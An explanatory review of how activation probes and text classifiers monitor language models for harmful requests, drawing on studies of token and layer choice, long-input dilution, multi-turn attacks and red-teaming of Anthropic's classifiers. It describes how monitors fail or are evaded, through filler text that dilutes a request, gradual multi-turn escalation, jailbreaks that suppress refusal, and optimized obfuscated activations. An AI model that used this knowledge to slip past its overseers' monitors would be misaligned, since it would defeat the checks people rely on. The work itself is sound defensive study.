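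The tokens where a concept appears are not always the best place to look for it. Probes restricted to those tokens had a lower AUROC than the mean (0.880 versus 0.919), though their accuracy was practically the same (0.828 versus 0.827).

### Tokens often matter more than layers

In the middle and later layers, the choice of layer often makes little difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested ten depths in each of its models. From three-eighths of the way up, the AUROC for any one concept and model varied by at most 0.04. Earlier layers were worse. An eighth of the way up, the AUROC for truthfulness was 0.82 to 0.89. Last-token probes in particular need some depth, because the model has to collect the context first. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), a simple probe scored about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers on both last-token and mean readings.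 The last-token score then rose to about 0.8 in deeper layers, passing the mean score.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) compared tokens and layers directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B reason through small mazes. To find out which move a model favored at a given token, they cut its reasoning off there and made it choose. They then used a probe to predict that choice from the activation at the same token. There were four possible moves, so chance accuracy was 25%.

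To find promising tokens without training a probe, they used a method that translates an activation into the words the model is disposed to produce. They ranked tokens by how much probability fell on words about direction, which they called "loudness". In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was right 80% of the time at the loudest tokens, compared with 66% for one trained and tested on random tokens. Probes were more accurate on loud tokens than on random ones at every layer, by 12 to 16 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 25 in the Qwen model. Moving from the loudest layer to the best one added less than 2 points in GPT-OSS-20B. The pattern held after they removed the direction words and their neighbors, so the probes weren't simply detecting the words "left" and "right".

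In these mazes, probing the token with the strongest signal in a sentence worked better than probing the punctuation at its end, where a popular rule of thumb would have placed the information. Earlier work had found that models partly summarize sentiment at punctuation marks. The same ranking of tokens may not hold for a safety monitor, because moves in a maze are very different from harmful intent. Still, a developer who tests every layer at one fixed token may be overlooking the more important choice, which is the token.

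Nemotron3-49B is an exception to the pattern for layers, because its last token distinguished tests from ordinary use only in the first few layers. The mean over tokens separated the two from the middle layers onward, but in the wrong direction, ranking about 70% of the pairs incorrectly. Flipping the sign would not be a safe fix, because the separation ran the other way on the benchmarks the researchers used for calibration. A monitor calibrated on one benchmark would therefore have done worse than guessing on another.

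### Harmfulness and refusal

Monitors for harmful requests face a more specific problem, because models encode whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it at different tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because chat models add formatting tokens after the user's text, such as a marker that closes the user's turn. When the researchers removed those tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that models decide whether to refuse at those tokens.

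Harmfulness and refusal usually go together because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by collecting harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful requests closer to other harmful requests and refused harmless requests closer to other harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by the model's response, with accepted harmful requests closer to accepted harmless ones and refused harmless requests closer to refused harmful ones. The researchers also checked neighboring tokens and found the grouping by harmfulness only at the end of the instruction, according to their forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

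Zhao and colleagues report that the direction from harmless to harmful requests at the end of the instruction had little in common with the direction from accepted to refused requests. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1, so a probe aligned with one direction would register only about a tenth of a difference along the other.

They also ran a causal test. After a harmless request, they asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", to which it should answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", which a push toward refusal would not do. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence because the refusal direction itself promotes words like "No".

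A monitor's probe at the end of the prompt may detect whether the model is about to refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. It would still do very well as a harmfulness probe on ordinary test data, where harmfulness and refusal nearly always coincide. But it would fail on harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which matter most. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppress refusal while the signs of harmfulness remain. Their detector, which uses the harmfulness signal, correctly classified 75% of one type of jailbreak prompt on the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

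*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the readings depended largely on which token that was, so the paper stopped using the direction as a comparison for refusal. Some signal remained after correcting for the final token. The finding comes from different models and doesn't invalidate the causal test, but anyone who trains a probe at this position should make sure that harmful and harmless examples end in the same ways.

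Last-token probes can nevertheless detect harm fairly well. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and last-token probes beat the mean over tokens on all three. On the Llama model, the last token scored 86.3, the mean 84.1 and the first token 80.6. A prompt's first token has no access to the words after it, so a good part of all three scores probably comes from opening words or from the mix of examples in the test set.

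### When extra copies protect a monitor

Redundancy makes monitors hard to evade only under certain conditions. When they hold, hiding information from a probe at one position should achieve little, because the same information sits at thousands of others.

Copies of the telltale information at other tokens and layers help a monitor only if it reads them. A probe on one token and one layer reads a single position out of thousands. In the white bear experiment, the copies at other tokens would not have helped a last-token probe.

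*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* suggests that reading more layers can help. In one test, the researchers added harmless text after jailbreak prompts. With 200 extra tokens, the F1 score of the last-token reading fell from 86.3 to 81.5. When they used the highest score from any layer instead, F1 fell only from 85.9 to 83.8. The last token still carried most of the signal from text 200 tokens back, and other layers recovered some of what was lost. However, the broader reading was slightly less accurate on the original prompts.

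The monitor also has to detect the information in the copies it reads. Attention can change the information's form while copying it, and the reversed signal in Nemotron3-49B shows that a probe may even score the copies as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Finally, extra copies help a monitor only if they don't always fail together. Suppose a monitor reads four copies and misses each one 20% of the time. It misses all four in 0.16% of cases if the failures are independent, but in 20% if they always coincide. Failures are unlikely to be independent in a language model because most copies come from the same source. If an unusual wording keeps the model from forming the original signal, no later token can receive a copy. Signals that the model computes separately, such as harmfulness and refusal, may offer better protection than many copies of one signal, though neither Zhao and colleagues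 nor *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tested this.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A probe can also be accurate without reading anything that affects the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found extreme cases in Pythia, a family of models whose developers released versions saved during training. Probes could read the correct answer to simple tasks almost perfectly from the earliest version tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The largest model's own answers were still close to chance at that stage (0.524) and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

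Xun also pushed the activations along the direction each probe read. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, this had no clear effect on the answers. Xun deliberately used a simple push, a fixed vector at a single place, so a more elaborate intervention might have worked. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but milder result, most clearly in Qwen3 14B, where probes did reasonably well but changing what they read had little influence on the model's words.

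Even a good probe gives weight to things that have nothing to do with its target. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is +1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, and n is noise that varies from text to text. The best linear probe has weights 1 and −1, because subtracting x₂ removes the noise and leaves s. By itself, x₂ carries no information about harm. But if something unrelated to harm raises x₂ by 2, the score of a harmful text drops from +1 to −1 although s hasn't changed.

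*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives this kind of noise correction as a reason the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best changes the model's behavior. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a probe's input the model itself relies on. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into simpler components called features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

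They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that the probe and the model shared changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and random ones 1%. The probe's reading, however, shifted by 24% when they removed the probe-only features and by only 5% when they removed the shared ones. On held-out data, the gap in changed answers was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the probe-only features had some effect on the model's answers.

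None of this stops a probe from working under normal conditions, because a monitor's signal only has to accompany the harmful behavior that developers care about, not cause it. Goel and colleagues' probes detected a planted mistake almost perfectly, but they were no better than chance at predicting whether the mistake would make the model's final answer wrong (0.47 to 0.53). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that pushing activations along a probe's direction made several models more likely to say that they were being tested, but the probe's score on a prompt barely predicted whether a model would say so unprompted (the correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models).

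The distinction matters more when something acts to weaken the signal. Changing features that only the probe uses can lower the monitor's score while the model behaves much as before. Features the model relies on are harder to change without changing its behavior, unless it can produce that behavior another way. Developers can check which kind their probe depends on, but the probe's weights alone are a poor guide. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features chosen by weight, 6.1% of the answers changed, compared with 17.6% when they also considered how active each feature was.

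## What do monitors miss when harmful content is a small part of a long input?

A user can now paste an entire code repository into a language model along with one short request. If the request is harmful, its tokens may carry a clear signal, but the monitor has to produce a single classification for the whole input. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often monitors fail on such inputs, using probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

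The researchers chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests about them look much like legitimate ones. Students and security staff ask models to explain past breaches and check code for vulnerabilities, and even ordinary programming questions somewhat resemble harmful requests.

### One request among 900,000 tokens

The probes learned almost entirely from short prompts. Of the 3,175 training examples, 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and none were long prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens each.

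To build the long test prompts, the researchers had Gemini name public code repositories related to a request, kept those with permissive licenses, and joined them into a prompt close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful versions similarly, placing the request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

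The thresholds also came from short prompts. For each probe, the researchers picked the threshold with the lowest error, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
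|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
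| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the text | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

A developer could not have predicted from the short-prompt results that the mean probe and the attention probe would miss attacks in long prompts. On long prompts, the mean probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished between them. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts. Its problem was missing attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that it "overtriggers" on long inputs.

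Small differences in the table mean little. There were 812 long harmless prompts, so a rate of 1.23% is ten prompts. The paper gives two sizes for the set of long attacks, 1,718 and 436, but most of the published rates match whole numbers out of 231. If 231 is right, the rolling-mean probe missed 7 attacks and the mean probe missed 229. A few prompts could then explain the gap between 3.03% and 1.34%, but not the gap between 87.88% and 3.03%.

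### Why averaging loses the request

Dilution explains most of this pattern. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, the surrounding code scores −0.5 per token, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean score is −0.4994, almost the same as for the code alone. Each token of the request would have to score about 4,500 to bring the mean up to the threshold.

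An attention probe would have to give each harmful token about 900 times the weight of a code token, which requires a gap of 6.8 between their attention logits. Training on short prompts hardly requires such a gap. The attention probe had learned to weight tokens selectively, but not selectively enough to protect it on inputs of this length.

The attention probe that was also trained on long inputs supports this explanation. It used the same kind of pooling and missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, so attention probes can find the request. But training it cost 22 times as much. The rolling-mean probe, trained only on short prompts, achieved a similar result because its ten-token windows prevent dilution.

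Two further comparisons suggest that the signal was present at positions the probes already read. Anthropic's moving average, which changes only how a trained mean probe pools its scores, cut the miss rate from 99.13% to 1.73%. Replacing a trained attention probe's weighted average with maxima cut it from 87.88% to zero. False alarms rose to 13.55% and 43.97% respectively, so part of the improvement came from flagging more prompts overall. But both monitors flagged a much larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones, which a monitor with no signal would not do.

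The model's forward-only flow of information supports the same conclusion for requests at the start of the prompt. Code that comes later can't change the activations of the request's tokens, so a probe that scores each token separately gives them the same scores whether 100 tokens follow or 900,000. If the monitor catches the short version and misses the long one, pooling must cause the miss. The argument doesn't apply to requests at the end, whose activations may change after so much code. Kramár and colleagues don't report separate results for the three placements.

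### The cost of keeping the highest score

MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. That many false alarms would make it unusable on real traffic, and its perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well it separates attacks from harmless prompts.

At this length, the maximum becomes extremely sensitive to single tokens. If each token independently had about a 1 in 520,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the probe would flag 82% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens, but only about 0.2% of those with 1,000. The real probe flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts.

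The error rates depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers also report results with thresholds that gave misses a fifth of the weight. With these thresholds, the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 23.40% of long harmless prompts and missed 0.87% of long attacks. The rolling-mean probe's misses rose from 3.03% to 9.96%, and those of the final design from the automated search rose from 4.76% to 30.30%. The mean and attention probes still failed, missing 100% and 92.21% of long attacks.

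All these thresholds came from short prompts, and a separate threshold for long ones might recover some of the losses. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so there was room to lower its threshold. The published error rates don't show how much that would help, because they come from fixed thresholds. An AUROC for long prompts alone would show whether the probe still ranked attacks above harmless code.

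A single overall score can also hide the problem. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and the rolling-mean probe missed 3%, but their weighted errors across all nine test sets were close, at 3.53% and 2.64%.

The ranking of the best designs is uncertain. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the rolling-mean probe beat the plain attention probe on overall error more than 99% of the time, but it beat the final design from the automated search only 51% of the time. They also tested only one kind of misuse, and the filler was always code. The advantage of windows seems to depend on the shift to longer inputs, since the plain attention probe did about as well as any other design on a set of public classification tasks without that shift, run on the smaller model Gemma-2 9B.

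### Separating dilution from length

A harmful request makes up a smaller share of a million-token prompt than of a short one, and the model has to process far more text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated the effects of these two differences for 15 safety guardrails, which are language models that label a text safe or unsafe.

Researchers placed short harmful samples in Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, guardrails caught 76% of the harmful samples at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. When the researchers instead repeated the harmful sample to fill the whole input, which increased the length without dilution, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, though length had an effect of its own.

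In another test, across six of the guardrails, removing everything except the harmful sample raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of filler instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Detection also fell as the input got longer when Chen and colleagues used conversations, Chinese text or code as filler. With code, it fell from 83.7% to 49.0%.

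In these guardrails, dilution happens inside the model, when the last token collects information from earlier ones. The guardrails aren't probes and don't average token scores. Across the six guardrails, the share of attention that the last token gave to the harmful sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) measured a similar spread of attention in an ordinary language model. As the input grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely it spreads, rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats. This is equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens to attention spread evenly over about 1,180.

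Last-token probes avoid dilution in their own pooling step, but dilution in the model's attention can still affect them. Neither study tested probes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Harmless text may also influence the verdict directly, besides taking up space. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examined guardrails on queries that came with retrieved documents, as when a chatbot searches for background before answering. Harmless Wikipedia documents pushed the verdicts toward "safe", which reduced false alarms but also masked unsafe content. The paper suggests that guardrails may associate informational text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the context becomes complicated. If the first explanation is right, the filler counts as evidence against harm, much like the code tokens with negative scores in the example above.

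### Coverage failure and deliberate evasion

Kramár and colleagues selected repositories by topic and license and put the requests in three fixed places. They didn't adjust the long prompts to lower a probe's score, so the misses are a coverage failure, meaning that the monitor's training didn't prepare it for this kind of input. The mean and attention probes read every token, but their training didn't cover inputs of this length. In deliberate evasion, by contrast, someone searches for inputs that score low or trains a model to produce low scores.

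A test on ordinary inputs estimates how often a monitor will miss harmful requests from users who aren't trying to evade it, but a determined user could evade it more often. A monitor that misses 3% of long attacks in a test might miss many more if someone could try different versions and learn which ones it flagged. A weakness to long inputs also makes evasion easier, since a user can exploit it without access to the monitor or its scores.

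Long training examples or a better pooling rule can close a gap in coverage for ordinary documents, but an adversary will change their inputs in response. Kramár and colleagues found a good solution for long inputs, yet they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### When the evidence builds over a conversation

The same study tested conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and became explicitly malicious over several turns. The comparison conversations looked similar but never turned malicious. All the conversations were synthetic.

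| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The probes that did well on million-token prompts missed more than a quarter of these attacks. The moving average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The test set contained 320 conversations, and the rates match a split of 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations. The difference between 3.28% and 11.48% in the last column would then be only five conversations.

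Monitors may miss this content because their pooling rules suit a short, strong signal, while a conversation may contain weak evidence at many tokens. Suppose token scores in harmless text are random and independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One kind of harmful text raises the scores of ten consecutive tokens by 5, and another raises every token's score by 0.1. The table gives the approximate AUROC of three pooling rules, assuming that windows don't overlap and that the ten-token passage exactly fills one of them.

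| Pooling rule | Strong passage in 1,000 tokens | Strong passage in 900,000 tokens | Weak evidence in all of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Highest ten-token window | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Highest single token | 1.00 | 0.99 or more | 0.58 |

When the evidence is weak everywhere, averaging cancels out the random variation and leaves the small increase of 0.1. Each ten-token window contains too little evidence to stand out, and the highest window in a harmless text may well score as high by chance. Keeping only the highest-scoring window protects a monitor from irrelevant text, but it also prevents the monitor from adding up evidence across windows.

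The Gemini results don't fully fit this explanation. Averaging should work well if the evidence is weak everywhere, but the linear probe that used a mean missed the most attacks, and the windowed probe missed fewer than the attention probe that pooled over the whole text. The conversations became explicit by the end, so the harmless opening may have diluted a strong local signal. Real scores also aren't independent, and a harmless discussion of security can raise the average throughout. The training set included only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may also explain the results. The study doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

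In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tracked the harmfulness signal through such conversations in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, measuring it at the last token of the user's message. The signal was weak in early turns and much clearer in middle and late ones, perhaps only because the requests became more explicit. It was strongest when the model had the full conversation. Removing the history or merging it all into one message generally weakened it.

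The latest message may not contain all the evidence, but the model can carry some of it forward from earlier turns. If it does, a rule based on a local signal could still catch the attack at a late message, provided the probe can detect the form the signal takes there. Husieva and Alvarez found that directions learned from single prompts were less reliable than directions learned from the final turns of conversations, which suggests that single prompts are poor training data for such a probe. Their findings are correlational, and they did not test a complete monitor.

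A conversation can also be harmful as a whole without containing an explicitly harmful request. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) consider assistants with access to private records, where a user can ask questions that each look harmless but together reveal something the user shouldn't learn. They argue that probes on single prompts are poorly suited to detecting this and propose tracking how the model's activations drift from turn to turn.

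The conversations in the Gemini study were easier in that respect because they eventually became explicit. But the study's probes read only inputs, at one layer halfway through the model. A harmful reply might have made some of the missed attacks easier to recognize, and another layer might have carried a clearer signal. Kramár and colleagues also didn't test whether a monitor could flag a conversation partway through, when stopping it would do the most good.

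## What has red-teaming of deployed monitors found?

Kramár and colleagues prepared their long prompts and conversations in advance. In red-teaming, a developer instead pays people to look for inputs that get harmful answers past a monitor, and these testers can change their approach after every failure.

The most detailed published results come from Anthropic, which has red-teamed four versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. These safeguards screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the newest version uses an activation probe, while the other three rely on separate language models that read the text.

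### How developers score red-teaming

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the scoring method that Anthropic has used since. Testers receive a list of harmful questions and look for a jailbreak that makes the guarded model answer as many of them as possible. The developers put the same questions to a model without safeguards and have a language model turn its answers into a rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer would contain. Another language model, the grader, counts how many of those points appear in the answer the tester obtained. The answer is a success if it earns at least half the unguarded model's average score on that question.

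Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used eight questions for each of the four versions. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight. Their main measure is the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They count queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because some people might have joined the program just to use the model.

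The rubric can make an attack look more successful than it was. In the program that Sharma and colleagues ran, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, and the researchers judged many of the answers much less useful than their scores suggested. The payment rules may also have led the program to understate what attackers could achieve, because testers earned their reward once their answers had half as much detail as the unguarded model's, and so had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

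Red-teaming also tests the software around a monitor. One report in that program at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a domain. The cause was a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had correctly flagged it.

A robustness result also means little without the false positive rate. None of the program's 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, but the prototype being tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The four versions that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared were much more practical, each refusing less than 0.1% of real traffic.

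### Reading prompts and answers separately or together

The earliest of the four versions had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The answer classifier didn't see the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that testers could get past this system when the harm was clear only from the prompt and answer together.

Stricter thresholds are a poor fix, as a simple example shows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 exchanges are harmful, and each of the 10 combines a certain kind of prompt with a certain kind of answer. Another 100 exchanges have that kind of prompt with an innocent answer, 100 have that kind of answer to an innocent prompt, and 790 have neither. A classifier that reads only prompts can't distinguish the 10 harmful exchanges from the 100 harmless ones with the same kind of prompt, so to catch the 10 it must also flag those 100, a false positive rate of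 about 10%. A classifier that reads only answers has the same problem, but one that reads both the prompt and the answer can flag just the 10.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, reads each new part in the context of the prompt. In red-teaming, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half.

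Reading the prompt and answer together may not explain all of the improvement. The exchange classifier was also a larger, more capable language model than the old answer classifier, and the new system took about 50% more compute to run. The classifier's training is a less likely explanation, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reused their standard prompt classifier without training it specially for exchanges.

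The old answer classifier never read the prompt's tokens, so it was restricted in the sense used for activation monitors. A probe that reads only the answer's activations is less isolated from the prompt, because those activations can carry information from it.

### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in four systems

The next version was a two-stage cascade, in which a small exchange classifier passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that reads all layers of the guarded model. The table gives the red-teaming results for all four systems, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

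| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to establish the ranking.

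The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate per attempt. The number found then follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, the chance of finding exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The lower end of the interval is the λ that gives a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many vulnerabilities as the testers did. The upper end gives a 2.5% chance of finding at most that many. For the production system, with one vulnerability, the two equations are:

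1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 198,000 attempts gives a rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, so the production system could be anywhere from far more robust to somewhat less robust than the separate classifiers.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but comparing the systems directly is also inconclusive. The separate classifiers and the production system had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If their true rates were equal, the production system would account for at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The comparison with the cascade is even less conclusive, because at the cascade's rate, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

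The evidence for joint reading is stronger, because three of the four systems use it. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those three, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favorable to joint reading would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but the systems were grouped this way after the results were known.

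The real uncertainty is probably greater than these figures suggest. Vulnerabilities can come in clusters, because a tester who finds one working attack may find several related ones. The number of attempts is also a loose measure of effort. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, making about 114 attempts an hour. Someone who automates small variations adds thousands of attempts but few new ideas, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt.

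Discovery times don't settle the ranking either. Four attacks on the separate classifiers succeeded on all eight questions, and testers reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. The production system's only high-risk vulnerability, which did not succeed on all eight, took 30 hours. Thirty hours was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, but the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even when every vulnerability is equally hard to find.

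The guarded model and the test conditions also changed between tests. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. From the cascade onward, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and rubrics for practice, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000, with more of the money going to universal attacks. The practice material and higher rewards should have helped the testers, but the new questions could have been easier or harder, so the net effect on the rates is unknown.

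The results also depended on who did the testing. No participant in the bounty program found an attack that got past the cascade and made the model answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's answers. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty result therefore describes what one group found under one set of rewards, and a more capable group may find more.

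Of the results here, only the production system's involve an activation monitor, and they don't isolate the probe's contribution. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also don't explain why the one successful attack worked. It would count as one vulnerability whether the cause was dilution, a signal outside the probe's coverage or an error by the text classifier.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did test the probe alone, including when they compared layers, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The red-teamers had been attacking other safeguards, so they had no chance to adapt to the probe. A fixed set like this helps developers compare designs quickly, but the team warns that relying only on such tests can lead developers to tune a system to a limited set of cases.

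### The capability cost of evasion

An attack that gets past a monitor is useful only if the model can still give a good answer. Many attacks disguise the request or the answer, and having to work through the disguise while solving the problem can make the model's answers worse.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%. The model therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

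Such losses matter most in tasks with many steps. Suppose a task requires five correct answers and the errors are independent. At 74.2% accuracy, the task succeeds 22% of the time. At 49% it succeeds 2.8% of the time, and at 32.3% it succeeds 0.35% of the time. Non-experts would be affected most because they usually can't check scientific answers themselves, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

This loss of ability doesn't prevent evasion, though. An attacker who can recognize a correct answer can discard the wrong ones, and some requests need only one good answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also infer from the large gap between the two disguises that attackers can probably develop others that preserve more of the model's ability.

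Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a later Anthropic study, that the protection also shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of biology and other science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so that poor prompting wouldn't exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort set to the maximum, lost 7.7%.

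In the five-step example, a model that loses 33.1% of its accuracy at every step keeps about 13% of its normal chance of finishing the task. The stronger model loses 7.7% at every step and keeps about 67%, so the disguise is a modest handicap for it.

Jailbreaks still reduce model performance in some cases. The drop tended to be larger on tasks that required more reasoning than on tasks that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell by 40% on average. These results are limited because all the models came from one company and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past current classifiers, so an average over all of them includes many attacks that a monitor would stop anyway.

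Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest attack they tested evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers with almost no loss of capability. They advise developers not to rely on capability loss when arguing that a frontier model is safe to release.

### Are activation monitors harder to attack than text classifiers?

There is some reason to expect probes to be harder to fool than separate text classifiers. A text classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards, so the guarded model may be able to decode a disguised request that the classifier can't. If it does, a probe may be able to detect the request's meaning in the model's activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the four-system work, similarly describes a model's internal representations as much harder to manipulate than its final output.

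*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and held up better under attack, whatever level of access the attacker had. The two kinds of monitor also made largely unrelated errors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found something similar on their red-teaming data, where two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's.

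However, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that inputs optimized against a probe can defeat it.

The two findings are compatible because one monitor can withstand attack better than another and still fail against someone who targets it specifically. Targeted attacks may succeed mainly by changing features that the probe uses but the model barely relies on. In that case, the signal would not have to move to a token or layer that the monitor doesn't read.

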